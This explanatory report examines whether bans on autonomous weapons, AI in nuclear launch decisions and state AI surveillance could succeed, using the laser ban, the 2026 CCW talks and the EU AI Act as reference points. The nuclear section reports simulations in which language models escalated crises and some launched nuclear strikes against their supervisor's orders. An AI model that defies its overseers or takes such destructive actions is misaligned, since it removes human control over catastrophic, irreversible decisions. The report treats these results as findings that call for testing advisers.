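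Military value counts most heavily against a ban. Autonomous weapons can work where no person could survive and react faster than any person can. They need not cause superfluous injury, because they are mainly a way of delivering other weapons. Armies can use them in ways that distinguish military targets from civilians. Breaches would be hard to prove. Crootof also pointed out that armies were already using autonomous weapons in 2015, when Human Rights Watch wrote that fully autonomous ones did not yet exist. The disagreement was partly about definitions, since there was no agreed line between a "fully" autonomous weapon and the systems already in service. Crootof thought autonomous weapons had more in common with crossbows and submarines than with blinding lasers.

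States may regulate weapons they will not prohibit, as they did with nuclear weapons. Crootof preferred a new framework convention with separate protocols on subjects such as accountability and proliferation. Failing that, Crootof agreed with Human Rights Watch that the CCW should set up a group of experts. The CCW did so, and that group has done most of the work since.

Part of Crootof's case depends on treating autonomous weapons as one category. A ban on one kind might do better on the same features, as Protocol IV did by banning one kind of laser. Natalie Nunn, writing for the Lieber Institute in February 2026, proposes such a ban. It would prohibit weapons that select and attack people without meaningful human control, limit their transfer, and regulate other autonomous functions, with stricter rules where civilians are present. Armies would also have to keep records that let investigators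 trace what a weapon did. Nunn wants the rules to refer to what a system may do, not what its owner calls it, because the label "primarily designed" has caused so much trouble in the protocol on incendiary weapons.

Nunn also warns against waiting. Teams can map and clear a minefield after a war, but an army's habit of letting software choose targets spreads through its training, purchasing and suppliers, and nobody can remove it that way. The argument assumes that this habit has not yet formed.

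### What armies already use

Only some of the ways armies use AI in targeting involve autonomous weapons. The American Maven Smart System, which may have supplied outdated information before the strike on the school in Minab, helps staff find and choose targets. A person still orders each attack, so Maven is not an autonomous weapon, however much it influences the decision.

Air defence is the oldest established use of autonomous weapons. For decades, the US Navy's Phalanx gun has been able to detect an incoming missile and shoot it down without an operator approving the shot, because the crew may have only seconds to respond. Few governments want to ban such weapons. The Phalanx's targets are mostly missiles and aircraft, and the ships that carry it operate well away from crowds.

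In Ukraine, the most important use is guidance in the last stretch of a drone's flight. The pilot picks a target through the drone's camera, and software keeps the drone on course if jamming cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, estimated in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. An army without it would need several times as many drones to do the same damage. When Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases in June 2025, its security service said some drones had lost their signal and finished their missions using AI. They were following planned routes to aircraft that people had chosen beforehand.

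Some drones may go further and choose targets themselves. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said a Russian attack drone, the V2U, could use AI to search for and select targets. Such claims usually come from the maker or the enemy, both of whom have reason to exaggerate. Descriptions of a drone's abilities also do not show how soldiers use it. A UN panel reported in 2021 that Kargu-2 drones had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya and could attack without a data link, but it did not establish that the drones chose those targets themselves.

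A ban on all autonomous weapons would therefore come too late to be preemptive. A ban on those that attack people might still come in time, because the best-documented uses are against missiles, aircraft and vehicles, or against targets that a person picked. But there seems to be little time left. Blinding lasers were also about to enter service in 1995, but no army was fighting a major war in which it needed them.

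### Where governments stood in 2026

The CCW's group of experts finished three years of work on 4 September 2026 by adopting a report by consensus. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, gave a summary at a meeting the following week, recorded in an automatic transcript, United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The group agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons and on measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable. It accepted that people must exercise control and judgement to comply with the law of war, and that users must be able to understand a weapon's likely effects. It left open whether any of this should become binding.

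Governments reacted very differently to the report. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had deleted important paragraphs at the last minute, but still wanted the text to serve as the basis for a treaty. Panama regretted the loss of passages on ethics and on how to apply human control in practice. France noted that the report did not settle whether a weapon may change the limits of its own mission, such as the area it searches. A weapon that can do this could go from being closely supervised to being unsupervised.

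Support for negotiations had grown quickly. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries when it called an earlier version of the text a sufficient basis for negotiating, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later, the number of supporting states had passed 70. Stop Killer Robots (2026), the main campaign for a treaty, counted 66 CCW parties among them, just over half of the convention's 128. By the review conference, the campaign listed 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it.

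On 29 October the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to ask the CCW to advance to negotiations. Løvold reports that the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against. The resolution did not specify a binding treaty, so the 98 is a better guide to support for new law than the 163.

Russia's delegate argued in September that existing law fully covers weapons that use AI, and that nobody had made a convincing case for new prohibitions. Russia also claims that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm done by war. It accepts that people must control the weapons, but thinks each state should decide how. The United States also prefers voluntary measures. It told the September meeting that experts needed more time to work out how existing law applies and when an army must review a modified weapon again. It proposed that governments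 share their practices.

The Russian claim deserves an answer because a precise machine might kill fewer bystanders than a frightened soldier. Error rates from real battles could test this, but armies do not publish them. The point about existing law is weaker because if each government decides for itself what control means, the law will mean different things in different armies, an outcome Austria says it wants to prevent.

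Most participating governments thought that the laws of war were not written for machines that make targeting decisions, according to Jurist. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. China welcomed further rules but asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept. India wanted more time and warned against stigmatising new technology. A ban without inspectors relies heavily on stigma, so India was objecting to one of the main things that might make the ban work.

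### How the treaty mandate disappeared

The seven states had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. In October, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on autonomous weapons, proposed a slower schedule, with 15 days of talks in 2027 and 15 in 2028. A clear majority backed his plan when the review conference met in Geneva on 16 November.

The plan failed within the week. According to Løvold, delegates had put its main provisions in square brackets by Thursday evening. On Friday night its supporters made one concession after another, hoping to bring in Russia and the United States. The proposed protocol became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements, and by about two in the morning the text provided only for negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and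 to the mention of prohibitions, and both had been removed by half past three.

Under the final document, the group of experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only after that whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, and any state can block a protocol. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, defended the result as a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and repeated its call for them. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted.

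On paper, supporters of a treaty had a stronger position than supporters of the laser ban did in January 1995, when 25 countries wanted a protocol and only the United States declared against one. The laser campaigners won because the United States changed its mind. Russia is now fighting a war in which drones do much of the killing, and it has told other governments that autonomous weapons have advantages. American officials described the LCMS as useless, but they haven't said the same of autonomous weapons.

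### Three possible bans

Proposals for a treaty differ mainly in how much they would forbid. The widest would ban all autonomous weapons, including ones that shoot down missiles. A narrower ban, which Nunn suggests, would cover only those that select and attack people. The narrowest would cover weapons whose behaviour their users cannot predict well enough. Since 2021, the ICRC has recommended that states adopt the two narrower bans and regulate other autonomous weapons.

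The table scores each version on Crootof's twelve features, with the laser ban for comparison. "Yes" means the feature is present and helps the ban. The scores are judgements, and Crootof scored only autonomous weapons in general.

| Feature | Blinding lasers in 1995 | All autonomous weapons | Those that attack people | Those that are unpredictable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low military value | Yes | No | No | Yes |
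| Other weapons can do the job | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Familiar, with well-understood effects | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Earlier rules on similar weapons | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Unlikely to disrupt armies or society | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Not yet part of armies' equipment | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Superfluous injury | Yes | No | No | No |
| Indiscriminate by nature | No | No | Partly | Yes |
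| Public alarm and campaigning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Committed states | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Clear and narrow scope | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Breaches can be identified | No | No | No | No |

A ban on all autonomous weapons does as badly as Crootof found, because navies would have to switch off the automatic defences that protect their ships, and governments that supported the rest of the treaty would probably refuse to join for that reason.

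A ban limited to attacks on people removes that problem. It also has a precedent that Crootof's account leaves out. More than 160 states have renounced anti-personnel mines, which kill whoever steps on them without anyone choosing that person. The comparison is imperfect, since mines do not move or search for people, and the recent withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty are a bad sign. But many governments have already accepted an objection to weapons whose victims no one chooses.

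People are also harder to judge as targets than tanks. A tank is nearly always a military objective, while a man carrying a long object may be a soldier, a farmer with a spade or a soldier trying to surrender. This version has a "partly" for indiscriminate effects in the table because the risk depends heavily on where an army uses the weapon, and may be small in a trench line with no civilians.

The ban on unpredictable weapons scores best of the three. Commanders do not want a weapon that might attack their own troops, and the law already forbids weapons that an army cannot direct at a military target. The report the experts adopted in September requires users to be able to understand a weapon's likely effects, so even Russia and the United States have accepted much of the principle.

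A ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons would be hard to define, because all weapons are somewhat unpredictable and someone would have to decide how much is too much. Suppose a drone picks a wrong target in one test out of a hundred. Its owner could call it reliable, but a critic could point out that an army launching ten thousand of them should expect a hundred wrong targets. The error rate would also change with the weather, the terrain and the enemy's camouflage, and outsiders could not check it without the test data.

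### A drone that loses its radio link

A common situation in Ukraine shows how the three versions would work. A pilot flies a small explosive drone towards an army truck and marks the truck on the screen. When the drone is 500 metres away, jamming cuts the link. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone will arrive in 18 seconds.

If the software only keeps the drone on course for the marked truck, a person has selected the target. The American Javelin missile has worked similarly for decades. A soldier locks it onto a tank, and it then guides itself. On the usual definition, none of the three bans would forbid this. It still carries a risk, because nobody can call off the attack. Someone running at four metres a second could cover about 70 metres in that time and be beside the truck when the drone hits it.

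Now suppose the truck disappears behind some trees, and the software looks for it and locks onto another truck, which nobody chose. The ban on all autonomous weapons would forbid the attack. We couldn't tell whether the ban on unpredictable weapons applied without evidence of how often the drone makes such mistakes. The ban on attacking people would forbid the attack only if a truck with a driver counts as a person rather than an object, which the treaty would have to specify.

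Drafters could reasonably treat vehicles as objects. This would keep the rule simple and let armies keep using autonomous weapons against tanks, which most of them will insist on. It would also mean that an autonomous weapon could legally kill a driver in the cab but not after he had climbed out. States accepted a similar inconsistency in the 1995 laser ban, which Crootof calls "morally bizarre" because it lets soldiers kill people with a laser but not blind them.

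In the last variation, the software finds no truck and dives at two soldiers on foot. The ban on attacking people clearly forbids this. The army could try to excuse it as a malfunction, but the software can attack people only if its developers made it able to treat them as targets.

A treaty could therefore borrow the wording of Protocol IV and ban weapons designed, "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions", to select and attack people without further human action. The drone would then be illegal even if its pilot normally kept control. Inspectors could examine a captured drone's software to see which kinds of object it treats as targets. But this evidence would be ambiguous, because a drone may also need to recognise people to avoid them.

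The case also shows that armies could keep much of what they want under a ban. The improvement in hit rates that Bondar reported does not require a drone to choose a new victim, because a pilot can mark the target before the signal fails. Both sides in Ukraine also fly drones that trail a thin optical cable, which jamming does not affect, so a person can stay in control to the end. But the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break, so armies would still be tempted to let drones choose their own targets. An army under attack by infantry, with its radio links jammed along the whole front, would gain a great deal from drones that could search for soldiers on their own.

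### The closest match

The ban on unpredictable weapons has the highest score of the three, but it is not the closest match to the laser ban. A rule against too much unpredictability would leave each army to judge its own weapons, and Protocol IV was meant to fix that same weakness in the rule against superfluous injury. Armies would find the rule easy to follow, largely because they would have to give up only weapons they already distrust.

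A ban on autonomous weapons that attack people comes closest to Protocol IV, the ban on blinding lasers. Like Protocol IV, it would forbid one purpose, permit the rest of the technology and allow no exceptions for emergencies. The rule would be simple enough for a soldier to remember, and a journalist could explain a breach in a sentence.

Autonomous weapons and blinding lasers still differ in military value. Few American officers wanted a blinding laser, while an army short of soldiers may badly want a drone that can hold off infantry without a pilot. In terms of the repeated game, the temptation to cheat is much larger, so a ban on autonomous weapons would need a better chance of detecting breaches than the laser ban has had. But breaches would be harder to detect, because the wounds look the same whether a person or a machine chose the target.

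The forbidden use would also need no special equipment. An army with ordinary attack drones could add a search mode through a software update in the middle of a battle, so commanders would have to obey the ban every day of a war, as submarine captains once had to obey theirs.

States that want the ban could adopt it outside the CCW. The General Assembly passed the Arms Trade Treaty by a vote in 2013 after three countries had blocked consensus. Løvold thinks governments serious about AI weapons will now have to negotiate elsewhere. But South Africa, which favours a treaty, warned in September against moving the talks, as did Russia, India and South Korea. Human Rights Watch argues that a ban can put pressure even on states that don't join. But the mine treaty has lost members on Russia's border, and those countries are the most likely to want drones that can find soldiers without a pilot.

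## Could states keep AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons?

Russia and the United States blocked treaty talks on autonomous weapons in November 2026, but earlier that year both had told other governments that people would keep control of their nuclear weapons. Many states now propose a rule that a person must decide on any nuclear launch. Like the laser ban, it would forbid one use without banning the technology, so armed forces could still use AI to maintain missiles or analyse data.

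The proposal has several of the features that helped the laser ban. Only nine states have, or probably have, nuclear weapons (the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, plus North Korea, Israel, India and Pakistan), and Scharre and Lamberth find that arms control is more feasible when few countries have to agree. The rule is also simple enough to state in a sentence, and most of the nine would gain little by breaking it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no leader would hand the most important decision of his life to a machine, and that authoritarian rulers are even less inclined to do so than elected ones. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests published by the Chinese armed forces found none for nuclear decisions, though they would be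 unlikely to publicize such a project.

One weakness in the comparison with the laser ban is that a blinding laser is a separate device, which an army can decline to buy. The nuclear rule concerns how a government arranges its own command system, so a breach might involve no new equipment.

### What governments have promised

Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, quotes most of the commitments made so far. These commitments differ in which steps a person must control.

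| Date | Who | Form | What a person must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Joint paper | Actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons |
| November 2024 | United States, China | Leaders' statement in Lima | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| December 2024 | United States | Statute | The carrying out of the president's decisions |
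| Spring 2026 | Russia | Report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference | Unspecified; people play a "decisive" role |
| Spring 2026 | United States | Report to the same conference | Informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons |
| November 2026 | United States, China | Understanding between leaders, as an American official described it | The launch of any major military operation |

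Only the statute is law, and it is a statement of policy that a later Congress could repeal. The 2022 paper has some of the broadest wording because "informing" a decision covers warnings and advice as well as the choice itself. In 2023 the US State Department included similar wording in a draft declaration on military AI that other countries could join, but the published version omitted it.

Russia's commitment is the most recent of its kind. Strategic Simplicity's *Messages from Moscow*, an analysis of the Russian report, found no earlier Russian statement like it and called it encouraging. The Russian passage refers to "technological progress" and does not name AI.

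The last entry in the table is the least certain. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would also cover conventional attacks, but Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons, and "involved" is weaker than "control". Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

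The nuclear-armed states have been much less willing to accept such a rule from others. On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), in which it demanded human control over the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications and urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies on how they would ensure this. According to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, 118 states voted in favour, 9 against and 44 abstained. The United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained.

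These votes do not show that any government wants software to launch missiles. The United States, Britain and France opposed the resolution three years after promising much of what it called for. They may have objected to the request for published policies, or to an outside body setting terms for their command systems.

The pressure continued in 2026 with little result. The Non-Proliferation Treaty conference ended without a consensus document for the third time in a row. On 4 December the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on all nine nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control, but all nine had boycotted the meeting (95.5 WSB, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, 2026).

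Kimball's collection, which gives examples and may not be complete, contains no commitment from India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea.

### From sensor to launch

A nuclear launch in response to an attack has five stages. Sensors pick up signs of missiles, analysts judge whether an attack is under way, staff prepare possible responses, a leader chooses one, and crews fire the weapons. A rule that covers only the leader's choice would still allow AI to influence the three stages before it.

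The first two stages have gone wrong without any AI. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missile exhaust. Better software might have recognised the sunlight. War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) argues that AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning.

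AI is already part of this work in the United States. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, told Congress that AI was "now integral" to its mission and helped it interpret large amounts of data. The Pentagon also plans to connect nuclear command to a network that uses AI to combine information from all the armed services, as Fujimoto and Benz describe.

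Combining information can make a warning less reliable than it looks. Suppose that on a tense night the chance of a real attack is 1 in 10,000. A satellite system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one night in a thousand. When it sounds, the chance that the attack is real is about 9 per cent, because false alarms are much more common than real attacks. If a radar of the same quality, working independently, also sounds, the chance rises to about 99 per cent. But if one program interprets both signals and makes the same mistake about both, the chance is still about 9 per cent. A president who sees two matching alarms cannot tell whether the chance of a real attack is 9 or 99 per cent.

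At the third stage, software could draw up the responses. Kimball describes a leader with little time receiving a list of countermoves devised by an algorithm. The list might leave out the options of waiting or calling the other side.

Experiments give some reason to worry about the advice an AI would give a leader. Fujimoto and Benz recount one in which five language models played the leaders of simulated countries. All of them escalated early, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions, although peaceful ones were more common. In a later test of twelve models, some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. AI Frontiers cites a King's College London study in which models turned to nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises. Such games cannot predict how a purpose-built military adviser would behave, and the models in the first two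 tests are now old. Still, the results suggest that governments should test any adviser for a bias towards escalation before a leader relies on it.

The leader then has to decide quickly. According to AI Frontiers, there have traditionally been roughly 15 to 30 minutes to check a warning and choose a response. New gliding missiles that steer around sensors could reduce that to less than ten. People under such pressure tend to trust a computer over their own judgement, which researchers call automation bias. AI Frontiers argues that political leaders are unlikely to blindly follow a machine's advice, since they seldom lack confidence in themselves. That is plausible for advice about how to respond, but confidence doesn't help a president judge whether a warning is real, because they have no independent way to check.

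These influences could add up. For example, software might report an attack with 98 per cent confidence, list three responses and recommend the second, which the president, with four minutes to decide, approves. A person would have made the decision, as the Lima statement requires, and crews would carry it out by hand, as the American statute requires. Whether this is consistent with the 2022 paper depends on what "human involvement" in informing the decision means. The three governments would have kept their promise if it means that an officer was watching the software, but not if it means that someone could check the warning without the software.

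AI can also increase the danger of nuclear war when it has no part in the decision to launch. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) gives the example of an attack with autonomous weapons on sites connected with an enemy's nuclear forces, which Kimball says India carried out during its 2025 war with Pakistan. A person thinking clearly could order nuclear retaliation for such an attack, and the proposed rule would not apply.

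### The argument for a dead hand

The best reason to automate a launch is the fear that an enemy's first strike would kill everyone entitled to order retaliation. Soviet leaders had this fear late in the Cold War and, according to Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, built a "dead hand" system known in Russian as Perimeter. Someone had to activate it during a crisis. If a command centre outside Moscow then lost contact with the Kremlin, a machine would check the atmosphere for signs of nuclear explosions.

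Accounts of Perimeter's final step are less certain. Former Soviet officers have described a small crew in a bunker who would make the final decision, then launch rockets that broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. Some Western writers have suspected that Perimeter could also work without the crew. War on the Rocks gives the officers' version general support, stating that earlier automated systems in nuclear forces always had direct human oversight.

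Perimeter may even have made a mistaken launch less likely. A leader who expects to die within minutes is under pressure to fire on a warning that could be false. If he knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies, he can wait to see whether any missiles land. But a disaster other than an attack could trigger a dead hand, and the system deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. Outsiders learned of Perimeter only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

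The same fear could affect any government with a small arsenal and a capital a few minutes' flight from enemy missiles. North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces provides for an automatic and immediate strike if an attack endangers their command system, but does not specify whether a machine or an officer would launch it. Kimball adds that AI could help states find and track one another's missiles and submarines, which would make governments less sure that their weapons would survive a first strike. If so, better AI surveillance would make governments more tempted to automate retaliation.

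Governments have ways other than AI to protect their ability to retaliate. Britain keeps a missile submarine hidden at sea, and each new prime minister writes a sealed letter telling its commander what to do if an attack destroys the government. A country without such submarines could give a few officers the authority to launch, though one of them might do so without good reason.

Perimeter exposes a gap in the proposed rule. A government could build a fully automatic system and argue that a person had decided on the launch by switching it on. To prevent this, the rule would have to require that a person decide after learning of the attack. Perimeter would then be legal as long as it kept its crew. The British letter would probably be allowed too, because the commander still has to judge that the government is gone and act on the instructions.

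### A promise that nobody can check

Outsiders could not easily verify any of this. Inspectors would have to learn how a command system works, and that knowledge would help an enemy disable it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) acknowledges that international limits on AI would be hard to verify and favours limits that states impose on themselves.

A rule against automating the launch decision can hold with little verification if no state wants to automate it, but such a rule may change nothing. A commentary in AI Frontiers argues that Presidents Biden and Xi found it easy to agree in 2024 because neither would ever have considered letting AI decide. Another, in War on the Rocks, argues that keeping AI from taking control of the weapons "does little to reduce the real risks of unintended nuclear launches". Both criticisms are fair if the rule covers only the final decision,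 but they apply much less if it also covers warning and advice.

The temptation to give AI a role in launch decisions could also grow. A rule against it would be hardest to keep in a crisis, in a state whose leaders expected an attack to kill them. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all have small arsenals and hostile neighbours, and none of them appears in Kimball's collection. The existing promises come from the other five nuclear-armed states, which have the longest experience of securing their forces against a first strike.

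Even so, a weak promise can be a starting point for a stronger one. China and Russia could adopt the 2022 wording on "informing" decisions, and the five governments could then work out what it requires. Kimball suggests, for example, physically disconnecting warning software from launch authority and barring AI from selecting nuclear targets. Governments would also regularly tell a group of experts how they use AI in nuclear command. So far the five have held no sustained talks on putting the principle into practice.

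A shared standard might also reassure rival states. If each side believed that the other's missiles could not fire without a person's order, it would have less reason to fear a war started by faulty software or to prepare to strike first. A statement alone gives a rival little reason to believe this. A published policy would be somewhat more convincing, because officers train by it and a government that abandoned it might have to explain why.

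Kimball also proposes that states give up plans for prompt retaliation, to reduce the temptation to use AI in launch decisions. A government that intends to wait until it is sure of an attack has less use for software that saves it two minutes.

Domestic law can make the promise harder to abandon quietly. An American bill from Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would require human oversight of every process that informs or carries out a nuclear launch, which goes further than the 2024 statute. The John Quincy Adams Society (2025), an American foreign-policy group, recommends such legislation to build confidence with China before deeper talks. Congress could question commanders about compliance and refuse money for systems that broke the law. China and Russia have no legislature that would hold their leaders to account in this way, so Americans would have to take those countries'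 promises largely on trust.

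## Could governments be stopped from using AI to watch and coerce their own people?

The laser ban is a poor model for stopping governments from using AI against their own people. An army that blinds enemy soldiers has to expect the enemy to do the same, but protesters subjected to face recognition have no comparable weapon, and other governments lose nothing directly. The restraint has to come from courts, legislatures, regulators, and the companies and foreign governments that control the equipment.

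The European Union has gone furthest in writing such restraints into law. Article 5 of its AI Act bans certain practices outright, and the first bans took effect on 2 February 2025. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reports that the final list was longer than the European Commission had proposed, and that data protection bodies and campaign groups such as EDRi and Access Now played an important part in the debate.

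### What Article 5 forbids

Social scoring means rating people over time by their behaviour or personal traits. Article 5 bans it when the score leads to bad treatment that is in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what the person did. The European Commission's guidelines on the bans give the example of a welfare agency that estimates fraud risk from details such as the nationality of a claimant's spouse. A bank that refuses a loan because the applicant failed to repay earlier ones does not break the rule, since the record and the decision belong to the same setting.

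A second ban covers AI systems that build or enlarge face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras. Another stops employers and schools from using AI to infer people's emotions from their faces, voices or other bodily data, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre may track its customers' moods this way, but not those of its staff. The emotion ban also doesn't cover police interviews or border checks, where the state has more power over a person than most employers do.

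The ban most relevant to protest is on live face recognition. Police may not scan faces in a public place and check them against a watchlist as people walk past, except for a few listed purposes.

Most of the bans in the original text, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces, cover "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of a system, so they forbid selling it as well as using it. The ban on live face recognition covers only its use.

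| Practice | Supply in the EU | Use | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Banned | Banned | Fair treatment based on relevant behaviour |
| Untargeted scraping of faces for recognition databases | Banned | Banned | None |
| Emotion recognition at work and school | Banned for that purpose | Banned | Medical and safety reasons |
| Live face recognition by police in public places | Allowed | Banned | Victims and missing people, imminent threats, suspects in serious crimes |

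A ban on selling live face recognition would have made the exceptions useless, because police need the equipment to search for a kidnapped child. The resulting rule resembles the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of poison gas but not its possession. A police force may own the cameras, the software and the watchlist, and it breaks the law only when it uses them for a prohibited purpose.

### The exceptions

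According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), police may use live recognition to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, or to avert a specific danger such as a terrorist attack. They may also use it to track down people suspected of a listed serious crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A member state must first pass a law permitting such searches, and it may permit fewer or none. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency the police may start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours. The police may not take action that harms someone's legal position solely because of a software match.

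These conditions are strict on paper. During the negotiations, civil liberties groups objected that the exceptions would still justify installing the cameras and software throughout a city. A later government could then look for demonstrators just by changing the watchlist.

Article 5's bans on certain police uses also mostly do not bind Ireland and Denmark, because both countries have opt-outs from EU policing law. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that these bans rest on the EU's powers over data protection, while the rest of Article 5 rests on its powers over the single market.

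A wider gap is that the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. An intelligence service can therefore use live face recognition on a crowd without breaching Article 5, although national constitutions and human rights law still apply. If the service lends the system to the police for an ordinary investigation, the ban applies because the use is no longer exclusively for national security. But the government usually decides what counts as national security, and outsiders seldom see enough to dispute its decision. Protocol IV gives governments similar latitude over their own lasers.

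### Fines, amendments and enforcement

A company that breaks Article 5 of the AI Act can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the online guide *Chapter II*. A police force has no turnover, and each member state decides whether regulators may fine its public bodies. The Act's largest penalties are therefore a greater risk to companies that supply surveillance than to governments that order it.

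Regulators have been able to enforce the EU AI Act's bans since 2 August 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that none had announced an enforcement action by early 2026, and that responsibility is spread among many authorities. Companies may have dropped the banned practices before the deadline, or nobody may have been checking. Complaints and inspection reports would help show which, but few authorities had published any.

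The EU amended the list in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (European Union, 2026). According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), the amendment added bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent and AI that makes child sexual abuse material, both applying from 2 December 2026. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) had identified this gap in May. Neither ban concerns state surveillance.

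### Hungary's banned march

Hungary provided the first serious test of the ban on live face recognition. On 18 March 2025 its parliament passed a law banning assemblies that break the country's restrictions on showing homosexuality to children. The obvious target was Budapest Pride, an annual march for gay and transgender rights. People who attended a banned assembly risked a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500), and the law let police use face recognition to identify them.

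Whether Hungary's police use of facial recognition breaches Article 5 of the EU's AI Act depends largely on whether the searches count as live. Police send a still picture to the state forensic institute, whose software compares it with photographs from official records. Under the Commission's guidelines, a search is live unless there is a significant delay, and a delay is significant at least once the person has probably left the place where the picture was taken. Civil liberties groups argued that the police could get results while a march was still going on. If so, the search would be illegal, because attending a banned march is a petty offence and fits none of the exceptions.

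If the police waited a week and then searched their recordings, the ban would not apply. Another part of the AI Act restricts such searches and requires a link to a crime, but the 2026 amendments postponed it, along with the other rules on "high-risk" systems, to December 2027. For someone who receives a fine in the post, it makes little difference whether the software recognised them that day or a week later.

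The European Commission said it was examining the law but had announced no decision by the time of the march. Budapest's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, had declared the march a city event that needed no police permission, but the police had banned it anyway. By most estimates, between 100,000 and 200,000 people marched on 28 June 2025, several times the turnout of earlier years. On 7 July the police announced that they would not act against people who had attended. In January 2026 prosecutors charged the mayor with organising a banned assembly.

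The size of the crowd probably mattered more than Article 5, since no regulator or court had applied Article 5 to the march. Fining everyone would still have been practical. If an official needed ten minutes to check each match and issue a fine, 100,000 fines would take about 17,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for ten people. But the government could not easily have punished that many people without political damage. A march of three hundred people in a provincial town would have much less protection, and nobody can count the people who stayed at home because of the cameras.

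An international court has condemned a similar use of face recognition. In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police used face recognition to find him, and a Russian court fined him for failing to give notice of a one-man demonstration. In July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. The judgment is a precedent against Hungary, which is under the court's jurisdiction. It did much less to restrain Russia, which the Council of Europe had expelled in 2022 and which no longer carries out the court's judgments.

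### Fining a company on another continent

Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of pictures of faces from websites and social media without asking anyone. A customer uploads a photograph of a stranger and receives matching pictures with links to where they appeared. The ban on untargeted scraping in Article 5 of the EU AI Act closely fits this business, but regulators had already acted against Clearview under the EU's older data protection law.

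Between 2022 and 2024, authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands imposed about €96 million in fines and penalties on Clearview, and several ordered it to delete people's data. There is no public evidence that it has paid. The company has no office in the EU, said it had no customers there, and called the Dutch fine of €30.5 million unenforceable. The Dutch regulator responded by looking into whether it could hold the directors personally liable, which would matter if they travelled to Europe.

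Britain's regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine the next year, reasoning that the company served only foreign police and security agencies, whose activities British data protection law did not cover. In October 2025 a higher tribunal rejected that reasoning and sent the case back, so more than three years after the fine it was still undecided whether Clearview owed anything.

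Two other cases were more successful. In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police, who were within its jurisdiction, 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000) because officers had used Clearview without authorisation. In the United States, civil liberties groups sued Clearview under an Illinois law on biometric data. In a 2022 settlement, the company agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private businesses nationwide, and to stop selling access to the Illinois police for five years.

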